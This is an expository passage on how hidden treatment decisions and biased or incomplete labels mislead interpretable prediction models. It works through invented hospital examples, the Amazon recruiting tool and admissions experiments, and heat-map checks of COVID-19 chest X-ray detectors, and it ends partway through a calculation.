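Nobody knows how the pneumonia patients with asthma would have fared with ordinary treatment, so we can't check a reader's guess about them. With an invented hospital, we can set the right answer in advance.

The numbers in the following table are invented. Each hospital can treat pneumonia with ordinary care on a ward or with intensive care. Patients without asthma always get ordinary care, and 10% of them die. Patients with asthma resemble those without it in every other recorded input. The physicians want to know a patient's risk under ordinary care, so "equal care" here means ordinary care for everyone.

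| Hospital | Asthma patients sent to intensive care | Asthma patients who die | Asthma term in the model | Asthma patients who would die under ordinary care | Asthma term under ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | 6% | −0.55 | 25% | +1.10 |
| B | None | 6% | −0.55 | 6% | −0.55 |
| C | All | 14% | +0.38 | 25% | +1.10 |
| D | 80% | 9.8% | −0.02 | Unknown | Unknown |

The asthma term is the log-odds of death for patients with asthma minus the log-odds for patients without it. If their death rates are 6% and 10%, respectively, the term is ln(0.06/0.94) − ln(0.10/0.90), or about −0.55.

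### Two hospitals with the same curve

Physicians at Hospital A send every patient with asthma to intensive care, where 6% die. At Hospital B, patients with asthma get ordinary care and 6% die, perhaps because they notice breathing trouble early and arrive less ill in ways nobody recorded. The two hospitals' records contain the same inputs and the same proportions of deaths, so the same training program will produce the same model from both, apart from chance variation.

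Both models estimate a 6% risk of death for a patient with asthma, but only hospital A has target specification bias. The estimate matches the risk under ordinary care at hospital B but is 19 percentage points too low at A, even though every death in A's file is recorded correctly.

Someone who sees only the learned function has to give both hospitals the same verdict, and will be wrong about one of them. A clearer plot would not help, because the two curves are the same. A and B were equally likely to produce this curve, so seeing it does not change the odds between them. A physician who looks at the curve and suspects A is relying on what she already knows about asthma and hospitals.

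Many other hospitals would produce the same curve, because the model shows only the average of the death rates with and without intensive care, weighted by how many patients get each kind of care. If a hospital sent a random half of its asthma patients to intensive care, and 2% of that half and 10% of the rest died, it would also record a 6% death rate among them. At that hospital, asthma would make no difference to the death rate under ordinary care.

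Zezulka and Genin trace the ambiguity of ordinary forecasts to this mixture. A forecast of low risk properly means "low risk, if you proceed as usual", but a physician deciding what to do will easily take it to mean "low risk, whatever you do". They also disagree with Tal about the pneumonia case. They think an admitting physician needs to know the risk under outpatient treatment, whereas Tal asks for the risk if all patients received the same quality of care. If they are right, Hospital B's model may also be misleading, because the hospital's records cover only inpatients.

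Deleting the asthma term, the simplest repair from the pneumonia work, would raise the prediction from 6% to 10% at both hospitals. That would bring A's model somewhat closer to the true 25%, but it would make B's model wrong where it had been right.

### A bias that surprises nobody

Hospital C also sends every patient with asthma to intensive care, but its intensive care is less effective and 14% die. The model's asthma term is +0.38. A physician who expects asthma to raise the risk sees that it does and doesn't question the term. Under ordinary care the term would be +1.10, so the model underestimates the risk under ordinary care by 11 percentage points. If the hospital later offered intensive care only to patients with a predicted risk above 20%, patients with asthma would no longer receive it.

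Whether readers notice a bias depends on what they expect, and only loosely on its size. Suppose treatment lowers the death rate for some condition from 12% to 9%, while patients without the condition die at 10%. The model's term for the condition changes sign and looks odd, although the distortion is only 3 points. If treatment instead lowers the rate from 25% to 11%, the distortion is 14 points, but the term still has the expected sign. Readers could detect the larger bias only if they knew roughly how large the term should be in log-odds, a scale few physicians think in.

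Readers who inspect a model therefore notice a bias only when it contradicts their expectations, as it sometimes does. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that models of heart disease and stroke commonly give blood pressure drugs a coefficient with the wrong sign. The drugs then seem to raise the risk, presumably because doctors prescribe them to people already at high risk.

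A less conspicuous example comes from a study of 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) estimated that 43% of 50-year-olds on haemodialysis, which filters blood through a machine, would die within ten years if kidney transplants continued as usual, compared with 59–62% without any transplants. The difference was smaller at age 70 because older patients receive fewer transplants. An ordinary model therefore shows risk rising more steeply between 50 and 70 than it would without transplants, and part of that rise comes from how doctors allocate kidneys. This is easy to miss because people expect older patients to die more often.

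Both figures are useful. A patient who may get a transplant and asks about her prospects should hear 43%. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend forecasts of this kind against the charge that any non-causal model is futile or harmful. But the patient's doctor has to know which figure a model gives. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review that found 16 models of time to death on dialysis. For five of them, the developers did not explain how they had handled transplants.

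### What treatment records add at Hospital D

At Hospital D, 80% of asthma patients go to intensive care, where 6% die, and 25% of those who stay on the ward die. The overall death rate is

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 25% = 9.8%,

almost the same as for patients without asthma. Most readers would conclude from a term of −0.02 that asthma does not matter.

An analyst who also knows which patients went to intensive care can say more. The risk under ordinary care is an average over both groups:

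P(Y(0) = 1 | asthma) = 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × q,

where q is the share of the intensive care patients who would have died on the ward. The records contain nothing about q, but it must lie between 0% and 100%. The risk under ordinary care is therefore between 5% and 85%. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, build on such worst-case bounds, which they trace to the economist Charles Manski. More patients would let the analyst estimate the two limits more precisely, but would not bring them closer together.

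The lower limit is the share of patients who die without getting the treatment. The upper limit is the share who either die or get the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues estimated that 34% of their 50-year-old dialysis patients would die before any transplant and that 95% would die or receive one. They estimated that 59–62% would die in a world without transplants. This range is much narrower because they made assumptions about how doctors chose patients for transplants.

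Assumptions narrow the range at Hospital D in the same way.

| Assumption about the patients sent to intensive care | Range for q | Risk under ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 5–85% |
| Intensive care did not raise their death rate | 6–100% | 9.8–85% |
| On the ward, they would have had between one and two times the risk of those who stayed there | 25–50% | 25–45% |
| Physicians chose them as good as randomly | 25% | 25% |

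The analyst can also work out what would have to be true for asthma to make no difference. For the risk under ordinary care to be 10%, q would have to be 6.25%. Physicians would have to have sent patients to intensive care who were at a quarter of the risk of those they kept on the ward, and intensive care would have to have given them almost no benefit. A physician can judge how likely that is. Rambachan and colleagues use the term "breakdown" level for the point at which a conclusion no longer holds, and calculate one for a comparison of credit scores across income groups at an Australian bank.

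Modellers often handle treatment without stating such assumptions. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) identifies "causal blind spots" in three common approaches. At Hospital D, ignoring treatment gives 9.8%, training only on ward patients gives 25%, and adding treatment as an input and then setting it to "none" also gives 25%. The last two answers are correct only if treatment was as good as randomly assigned.

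Hospital A's own data allow no estimate. It has no ward patients with asthma, so the equation reduces to q, and the risk could be anything from 0% to 100%. Treatment records would show that these patients are missing, but the risk would still be unknown. If an analyst trains a GAM only on the patients who got ordinary care, the training file contains nobody with asthma, so the program leaves the asthma term at zero. It will then give a new patient with asthma a risk of 10%, with no warning that the figure has no data behind it. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* describes predictions for kinds of patient missing from the training data as "essentially 'guessing'".

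### How to tell the hospitals apart

Adding a column that shows who went to intensive care is enough to distinguish Hospital A from Hospital B. It also shows that Hospital C's unremarkable curve describes only patients who had intensive care. But the column helps only if it records the treatment that made the difference. If nurses at Hospital B checked on asthma patients every hour and nobody wrote this down, the column would show ordinary care for everyone, even though the extra attention accounted for part of the low death rate. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) similarly warns that, in studies of prediction models in use, the records may not show everything clinicians did.

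Differences between physicians can narrow the range of possible risk under ordinary care at Hospital D. Suppose five physicians see equal numbers of asthma patients, and each patient gets whoever is on duty. Four of the physicians send 95% of these patients to intensive care and the fifth sends only 20%, which averages out at 80%. If a quarter of the fifth physician's ward patients die, those deaths amount to 20% of all her asthma patients. Anywhere from none to all of the 20% she sent to intensive care might have died on the ward, so the risk under ordinary care among her patients is between 20% and 40%. If her patients are like everyone else's, the range for the whole hospital narrows from 5–85% to 20–40%.

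Rambachan and colleagues describe this method and mention the shift or weekday on which a patient arrives as another possible source of variation. The method fails if the sickest patients tend to arrive on certain days, or if the fifth physician also gives better care on the ward. It does not work at Hospital A, where every physician makes the same choice.

A trial elsewhere could supply the missing information for Hospital A. Sperrin and colleagues discuss models that take a treatment's effect from trials and keep it fixed while fitting everything else to ordinary records. Suppose a trial found that intensive care multiplies the odds of death by 0.19 in pneumonia patients with asthma. The odds of death at Hospital A are 0.06/0.94, or 0.064. Dividing by 0.19 gives odds of about 0.34 without intensive care, a risk of 25%.

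The answer depends heavily on whether the trial's patients resemble the hospital's. If the only available trial covered pneumonia patients in general and found a factor of 0.5, the same calculation would give 11%. Sperrin and colleagues add that the trial estimate must account for the same inputs as the model, and that the calculation can count a benefit twice. If a drug has already lowered a patient's blood pressure from 140 to 130, a model that includes both the drug's full effect and the new reading will underestimate the patient's risk.

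Physicians are often the quickest source. At Hospital A, a physician could explain that everyone with asthma goes to intensive care. At Hospital D, whether 25% is a reasonable estimate depends on why some patients stayed on the ward. If there was no free bed, treatment may have been close to random and the estimate is reasonable. If they looked well, it is too low. Van Geloven and colleagues say that only the people responsible for the treatment decisions can verify the corresponding assumption in their dialysis study.

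Acting on the model would also show whether a hospital is A or B, but it would put patients at risk. If A's physicians stopped sending patients with asthma to intensive care, those patients' death rate would rise from 6% to 25%, though someone would at least notice that the predictions had failed. At Hospital C, AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, could hide the harm. Suppose beds are short and the physicians reserve intensive care for patients with better prospects, so that those with asthma go to the ward and 25% of them die. If 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma and the model uses no other input, its AUC rises from 0.52 to 0.57, because the patients it ranked as higher-risk now die more often.

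van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen without extreme assumptions. Checking the predicted percentages would reveal the change at C, since the model predicted 14% and 25% died. But a mismatch of this kind can also be good news, as when doctors treat the patients a model rated as high-risk and more of them survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in the setting they study, a model whose percentages are right both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes at all.

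### Why causal models still need inspection

If physicians want the risk under ordinary care, building a model that predicts it may seem simpler than reading curves for clues. Statisticians call this "prediction under interventions", and recent work widely recommends it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* suggests training such models on randomized trials where possible, and otherwise on ordinary records with adjustment for the reasons behind treatment. Most models in use don't do this. A review from October 2026, *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, finds that most available models in its field predict outcomes under the care that patients actually received.

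But a causal model requires someone to decide in advance which treatment matters and to record who received it. At Hospital A, the odd asthma term could be an analyst's first reason to ask about intensive care. The model also requires conditional ignorability, and either untreated patients of every kind or an estimate from elsewhere. Hospital A doesn't meet the second requirement, and Hospital D may not meet the first.

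A good fit to the data cannot replace these assumptions. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, note that no dataset contains true treatment effects for a program to learn from. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) sets out to test a model of untreated risk on ordinary records. Analysts can do this, but the test has to adjust for treatment decisions too, so it relies on similar assumptions.

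Rehill and Biddle argue that causal models need to be transparent, partly so that analysts can find "bad controls", inputs that should not be in the model. A hospital's blood oxygen reading would be a bad control if it was taken after intensive care had begun, because the treatment may already have improved it. Causal models can also be harder to read than ordinary ones. When Rehill and Biddle tried to explain a model of the effects of raising Australia's school leaving age, they found the existing tools poorly suited to the task, and a version of the model simple enough to read had unacceptably large errors.

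Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, used the records of 710 prostate cancer patients in Turin, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. The researchers used a causal model to estimate how surgery and other factors affected the risks of cancer spread and of death from other causes, then simulated a group of similar patients in which nobody had surgery.

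Zugna and colleagues' method closely reproduced the observed rates of surgery and cancer spread, which they took as a sign that the models were well specified. But the estimates implied that surgery cut the rate of death from other causes by 61%. Removing the prostate is unlikely to prevent heart attacks, and the researchers think surgeons probably chose patients who were healthier in ways that age, other illnesses and deprivation did not fully capture. The simulation therefore probably overestimated how many patients would die of other causes without surgery.

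The implausible estimate revealed a doubtful assumption that the check on fit had not. The same models implied that surgery cut the rate of cancer spread by 36%, though the data were also compatible with no effect. That figure looks reasonable for a cancer operation, so readers would not suspect it, even if the choice of healthier patients had distorted it too.

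## Hiring and admissions models that penalize signs of gender

Models that rank applicants for jobs or university places often learn from judgements of earlier applicants. Blood tests helped expose the bias in the health-cost score, but no comparable measure exists for how good an engineer an applicant would have been. So when a model penalizes a sign of gender, most people conclude that the earlier judgements were prejudiced. That conclusion is a guess about the labels, just as intensive care was a guessed explanation for the asthma term, and there is a serious alternative.

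### What Reuters reported about Amazon

In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) described the best-known case for Reuters. Five people familiar with the project told him anonymously that Amazon had been building programs to review résumés since 2014. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave each applicant one to five stars.

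By 2015, Amazon had realized that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models penalized the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but the sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

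The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. According to Mashable's *Amazon's sexist recruiting algorithm reflects a larger gender bias* (2018), Amazon said it had dropped the project because of these poor results, after dealing with the gender problem early on. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

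Dastin attributes the bias to the models' training data, ten years of résumés that came mostly from men. He doesn't say what label the models were trained to predict. It could have been an interview, a job offer, or a manager's later rating, or they may have had no label if they only looked for patterns they had seen before.

Others filled this gap in different ways. Goodman (2018) wrote in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, for the American Civil Liberties Union, that the tool had data on the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers, who were overwhelmingly male, and looked for similar résumés. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) summarizes a White House document in which a hiring tool "learned" that employees were mostly men and rejected women. Both accounts differ from Dastin's, which concerns everyone who applied, whether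 or not Amazon hired them.

Whether a shortage of women among applicants leads a model to penalize signs of gender depends on how the model scores résumés. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply, and the company hires 10% of each. The word "women's" will not help a model predict who gets hired, because the hiring rate is the same for men and women. But a program that scores résumés by their resemblance to those of the 90 men and 10 women hired could mark the word down because it is rare, even though the company treated men and women alike.

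If the label was the later performance of people Amazon hired, prejudice could even have had the opposite effect. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, analyse managers who hold one group to a higher standard and who also notice unrecorded things about applicants. The members of that group who get hired will tend to be better than their résumés suggest. If the company measures performance fairly, a model trained on it will therefore rate the group more favourably the more prejudiced the managers were. A model trained on the hiring decisions, by contrast, inherits the managers' prejudice.

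If the results were close to random, some of the weights on 50,000 terms were probably noise, especially for words that few applicants used. But the reported weights on "women's", the two colleges and the verbs all favored men, which would be a surprising coincidence unless Dastin's sources remembered only the examples that fitted this pattern.

### How unbiased labels can produce the same penalty

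Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) challenge the usual reading of the Amazon case in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They point out that a model may lack an input that matters for the job and is more common in one gender. Signs of gender then stand in for the missing input, and the model penalizes them even if every label is fair.

In an invented example, applicants deserve a score of 10, plus 5 if they have a certain skill. Reviewers can see who has the skill. The model's input doesn't include the skill, but it does include something on each résumé that reveals the applicant's gender.

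| | Missing skill | Biased reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Men who have the skill | 60% | 50% |
| Women who have the skill | 40% | 50% |
| Reviewers' adjustment for gender | None | +0.5 for men, −0.5 for women |
| Model's prediction for men | 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 13 | 10 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 = 13 |
| Model's prediction for women | 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 12 | 10 + 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 12 |
| Prediction for a skilled applicant once the model has the skill as an input | 15 for men and women | 15.5 for men, 14.5 for women |

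Two different histories lead to the same model, as with the constructed hospitals, where treatment was the hidden process. In both cases, someone who reads the model's weights will find a one-point penalty for women.

The penalty can do harm even when the labels are fair. In the missing-skill case, a woman and a man who both have the skill deserve 15, but the model gives her 12 and him 13. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) defines as drawing different conclusions about the productivity of two people who look the same on paper but belong to different groups.

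The cause does affect what a repair would do. Suppose half the applicants are women and the company removes the gender term, so that everyone gets 12.5. If the cause is biased reviewers, that is the correct average for both groups. If the cause is the missing skill, it is half a point too high for women on average and half a point too low for men. The company might still prefer to remove the term, since identical résumés would then be treated identically, but only information about the skill would make the predictions more accurate.

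### The two decompositions

Isley and colleagues measure a model's bias by rewriting each application to look as if it came from a man, rewriting it again to look as if it came from a woman, and comparing the predictions. If X is an application, T(X, m) and T(X, f) are the two versions, and h is the model, the bias is

bias(h) = E[h(T(X, m)) − h(T(X, f))].

A positive value means that the model favours men. To separate the possible causes, let Y be the fair score, G the applicant's gender and B whatever reviewers add or subtract because of gender. The model μ predicts Y, the model ν predicts Y + B from the same inputs, and π is the probability, judged from those inputs, that the applicant is a man. Then

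bias(ν) = bias(μ) + (E[B | G = m] − E[B | G = f]) × E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))].

The trained model's bias equals the bias it would have had with fair labels, plus the reviewers' favouritism multiplied by how much the rewriting changes the apparent gender. In the example, the inputs reveal gender perfectly, so the last factor is 1. The total is 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 for the missing skill and 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for the biased reviewers, and an outsider who audits the model sees only this total.

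Their other formula explains how a model trained on fair labels can be biased at all. For a linear model with inputs R = r(X),

bias(h) = sᵀ Var(R)⁻¹ Cov(R, Y), where s = E[r(T(X, m)) − r(T(X, f))].

Here s lists how much each input changes, on average, between the two versions of an application. The rest of the expression gives the inputs' weights in an ordinary linear regression. The bias is the sum of each input's change multiplied by its weight. In the missing-skill case, the only input is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, so it changes by 1. Its weight is 13 − 12 = 1, so the bias is also 1. Replacing Y with the biased reviewers' scores gives the same weight and bias.

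The formula for biased labels assumes that reviewers' favouritism depends only on gender, but it may also depend on the rest of the application. In *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 invented applications to American employers in 2016 and 2017, with names and credentials assigned at random. Adding programming and data-analysis skills narrowed the gap in callbacks between White men and other applicants by 3.7 percentage points in jobs that employers can screen by fixed criteria, but did not narrow it in jobs that depend more on subjective judgement. If reviewers' favouritism varies in this way, the formula is only approximate.

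### An experiment with real applications

Isley and colleagues tested these ideas on 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as fair. They then added bias by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points, with b between 0 and 2.5, plus random noise. This meant they knew how much bias a model could have inherited.

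The researchers converted the résumés, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts into text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Their models used about 1,000 of these numbers and some structured data, such as test scores, but no explicit record of gender. The individual embedding numbers have no readable meaning, so nobody could have spotted a penalty on "women's" by reading the weights, and the researchers had to use rewritten applications instead. A language model changed pronouns, titles and references to organizations such as sororities, and each applicant received the name of a past applicant from the same country.

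Leaving out gender made little difference, because a model trained to predict it from the embeddings achieved an AUC of 99.6%. Rewriting an application changed the estimated probability that its author was a man by 0.91 on average. With the original scores as labels, the admissions model had a bias of −0.64 ± 0.56 points, meaning that it slightly favoured women. The formula therefore predicts a bias of

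−0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91 = 1.18

points in favour of men when b is 1, and 3.91 points when b is 2.5. The measured bias broadly followed these predictions. If the programme had admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores, almost no women would have got in at b = 2.5, and the original scores of the admitted class would have fallen as well.

The model's initial bias against men is the closest thing to real evidence for the missing-input explanation. The bias almost disappeared when Isley and colleagues gave the model more information, including details of past academic performance that the embeddings captured poorly. The admissions officers' scores also showed no significant gender gap among applicants with similar qualifications. Men scored 0.17 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.41. Without these results, an auditor who found the initial bias might have accused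 the officers of favouring women.

The margin of error on −0.64 is nearly as large as the estimate. The researchers suggest a missing input as one possible explanation for the result, but do not identify a particular one. They also suggest this as a possible explanation for Amazon's case, but have no evidence from Amazon's data.

### Choosing the inputs with a rubric

Hiding signs of gender may not be enough, because the researchers could still predict gender from the embeddings of redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3%. Amazon's sources similarly worried that making the tool neutral to a few terms would leave other signs of gender. Another remedy is to average the predictions for the male and female versions of each application, so that switching between versions has no effect. In the experiment, averaging also cancelled the model's slight preference for women, which had apparently been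 making up for missing information. As a result, the averaged model admitted fewer women and a weaker class than the rubric model that the researchers proposed instead.

Isley and colleagues based this model on what admissions officers look for. They worked through the programme's scoring guide with the officers and drew up a rubric of 396 measures, such as grades in calculus, years of work in different sectors and the strength of a recommender's endorsement. Of these measures, 335 came from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each application and filled in the values, which the admissions model used instead of the embeddings.

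The rubric contained little information about gender, which could be predicted from it with an AUC of only 61.7%. Rewriting the applications had almost no effect on the rubric model's predictions at any level of injected bias. Among the methods tested, it also selected the classes with the most even gender balance and the highest original scores.

As the injected bias grew, the embedding model predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric model did, but the original scores less accurately. A developer who had only the biased scores would therefore have picked the wrong model. Isley and colleagues connect this result to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' finding that extra inputs can make predictions of the true target worse. That work did not provide a method for choosing which inputs to leave out, and a rubric is one such method.

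The comparison somewhat favors the rubric, because the researchers judged the models by the officers' scores and built the rubric from the officers' guide. To address this, they repeated the experiment with first-year grades in quantitative courses, which are less likely to be biased. The rubric model again selected better students than the embedding model, though this check covered only students who had enrolled.

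A rubric also cannot correct a bias in how reviewers weigh legitimate qualifications. In another experiment, Isley and colleagues raised the scores of applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. Changing names and pronouns still had almost no effect on the rubric model, and it selected more women than the embedding model. But the quality of the class it selected fell as the advantage for those majors grew, and eventually dropped below that of the class selected by the embedding model. The rubric included the applicant's major, so the model could learn to overvalue it. Someone reading the weights would see a large bonus for economics, which might look reasonable for a degree in public policy.

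The method takes a lot of work and depends on the language model that fills in the rubric. The researchers tried it at only one programme. When GPT-5-mini read a rewritten application, most measures barely changed but a few shifted noticeably, and the researchers did not repeat the process with another model.

### Tests that separate the two explanations

The easiest audit is to change the signs of gender in applications and give the model both versions. This tests the model and not the people who made the labels, so it can't show whether biased labels or a missing input caused a penalty. In the worked example, it would find the same one-point gap in both cases.

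*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) adapted a well-known test of human employers to audit eight language models, using applications from 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. The models rated the female versions of the applications moderately higher. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 13 models for gender bias on American job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, returned a yes for men 1.92 percentage points more often than for women, while ten of the other twelve favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

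Nobody had trained these language models on a particular employer's decisions, so the gaps are not evidence about any employer's recruiters. The direction of the gap may not be stable even within one model. GPT-3.5 favoured women in the teaching applications but men in the job postings, though the researchers may have used different versions. Passing the audit also does not show that a model ignores gender. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a program that deletes names and pronouns before scoring will not react to changes in them, but may still infer gender from the remaining text.

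A more informative test is to measure the suspected missing skill and add it to the model. In the example, the penalty would disappear if the skill explained it and would stay at one point if the reviewers were biased. The analyst can also work out how large a difference in skill the explanation needs:

gap explained = value of the skill × (share of men with it − share of women with it).

A skill worth 5 points explains a one-point gap between men's and women's average scores only if the shares of men and women who have the skill differ by 20 percentage points. If a test of applicants showed a difference of 4 percentage points, the skill would explain only 0.2 points of the gap, and the analyst would have to look for another cause.

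An input should be added only if it ought to affect the decision. If reviewers gave economics majors an undeserved bonus, adding the applicant's major to the model would shrink the gender penalty and make the reviewers look fair. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) warn against both this error and leaving out a relevant input. They first use all the available information to estimate how well each possible decision would turn out, then compare groups after adjusting for that estimate alone. They also check how much an unmeasured factor could change the answer. Their method is for decisions with a clearly measurable aim, which many hiring decisions lack.

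An analyst can test the reviewers directly by giving them applications that differ only in signs of gender. Both versions must state whether the applicant has the skill. Otherwise, reviewers who know that more men have it may guess from the applicant's gender, which would look like a preference for men. If the application shows the skill, fair reviewers in the example would give both versions 15, while the biased reviewers would give 15.5 and 14.5.

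The analyst also has to test the reviewers whose decisions trained the model, because gender bias varies between employers and jobs. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* reports on more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 companies. On average, employers contacted men and women at similar rates, but some favoured men and others favoured women, and the gender gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The average is therefore weak evidence about any one employer. Braun and colleagues found that White women applying for management jobs received significantly fewer callbacks than otherwise identical White men, and that gaps were generally smaller where employers could rely on tests and certificates.

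Amazon's 500 models covered many jobs and learned from a decade of résumés. To test whether prejudiced hiring explains the penalty on signs of gender, an analyst would need to know which decisions, if any, served as labels and who made them. Some of those people may have left the company before anyone noticed the penalty, and others may have changed how they judged applicants.

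## Chest and knee X-rays, and tests of whether people notice faults

Like the text embeddings in the admissions experiment, the individual inputs of a neural network that interprets X-rays have no readable meaning. A risk curve for one pixel would be useless, because that pixel may fall on a rib in one patient and on the heart in another. Researchers instead look for the parts of an image that affected the prediction, and usually show them on a heat map.

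### How programs compute heat maps

The simplest method is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the prediction changes. Other methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the network's output changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used a version called expected gradients. The importance of pixel i in an image x is

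φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ],

where f is the network's output, x′ is a comparison image drawn at random from a reference set, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The program blends the two images in the proportion α and measures how sensitive the output is to pixel i at that point. It multiplies this by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images, then averages over many comparison images and blends. The results for all the pixels add up to the difference between the output for this image and the average output for the reference set. A heat map therefore divides one prediction among the pixels, but it does not give the rule behind the prediction.

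Two invented networks show the difference. Network A adds 1 to the log-odds of disease if the image has a certain text marker and another 1 if the patient's shoulders are high in the frame. Network B adds 2 if both are present and nothing otherwise. For an image with both, compared with a reference image with neither, the formula assigns the marker and the shoulders 1 each in both networks, so the heat maps are identical. But erasing the marker would lower A's output from 2 to 1 and B's from 2 to 0.

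A bright patch is also hard to interpret because it marks only a place in the image. A patch over a lung could mean that the network reacted to cloudy tissue, the sharpness of the picture or how the patient was standing. Someone who correctly guesses that the network used a letter in the corner still has to find out why that letter correlates with the disease, which depends on how hospitals take and store X-rays.

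### COVID-19 detectors and where their images came from

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave's team at the University of Washington doubted these results because so few images of the new disease existed, according to the university's computer science school (Allen School, 2021). Developers had often taken positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the collections would predict the label, even if it had nothing to do with lungs.

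DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks on two datasets. One was a mixed dataset that imitated the published studies. The other was Spanish, and they expected it to cause fewer problems because its positive and negative images came from the same region.

| Collection | Source of the images | Images | With COVID-19 | Taken front to back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed dataset: GitHub-COVID | Figures in publications and websites | 408 | 312 | 26% |
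| Mixed dataset: ChestX-ray14 | One American hospital | 112,120 | 0 | 40% |
| Spanish dataset: BIMCV-COVID-19+ | Several hospitals in the Valencia region | 1,596 | 1,596 | 58% |
| Spanish dataset: PadChest | One hospital in Valencia | 96,270 | 0 | 5% |

The model that DeGrave and colleagues trained on the mixed dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset but only 0.76 on the Spanish images. Training on the Spanish dataset gave 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on the mixed ones, so the shared region had not helped. They describe the drop to 0.76 as a loss of half the predictive performance. That is about right when measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, since the margin shrank from 0.49 to 0.26. The Allen School's statement that accuracy fell by half is misleading, because half of 0.992 would be no better than guessing.

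The drop could have had a less worrying cause, a difference in which X-rays counted as positive. People who publish an X-ray of COVID-19 probably choose one with visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. This raised the AUC on the mixed dataset from 0.70 to 0.74, so most of the gap remained. Simpler models didn't close it either.

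The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the diaphragm, image corners, arrows, and the letters that staff add to mark the patient's left or right side. The letters differed in style between the collections, and the arrows appeared only in the GitHub collection, which includes many figures from articles.

### Checking the heat maps

DeGrave and colleagues checked the maps by editing images. In one pair, they put the side marker from a positive image onto a negative one. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to about even. The reverse swap lowered the positive image's log-odds from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%. Both changes were larger than nearly all those from 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Swapping markers that the maps had not highlighted had an effect no larger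 than expected by chance.

They also copied a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. This raised the log-odds by about 6.5 but left the probability below 1%. These tests show that the networks used markers and position in the edited images, but not what share of all predictions depended on those features.

To look for differences that the maps might miss, DeGrave and colleagues trained two networks to redraw images. G turned negative images into convincing positive ones, and F did the reverse. Training pushed F(G(x)) to be close to x, to preserve whatever did not need to change. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also different markers and borders. On these images, the detectors' AUC fell from 0.99 to between 0.11 and 0.14, so they mostly took each image for the opposite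 class. Because the redrawing changed lungs and markers together, this result does not separate the effect of genuine signs of disease from that of shortcuts.

One likely shortcut requires no heat map to find. Technicians often take an X-ray front to back when a patient is too ill for the standard view, so the direction partly records how ill the patient seemed, much as the hour of a blood test did in the Boston records. In the Spanish dataset, a rule that called every front-to-back image positive would score

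AUC = 0.5 + (0.58 − 0.05) / 2 ≈ 0.77

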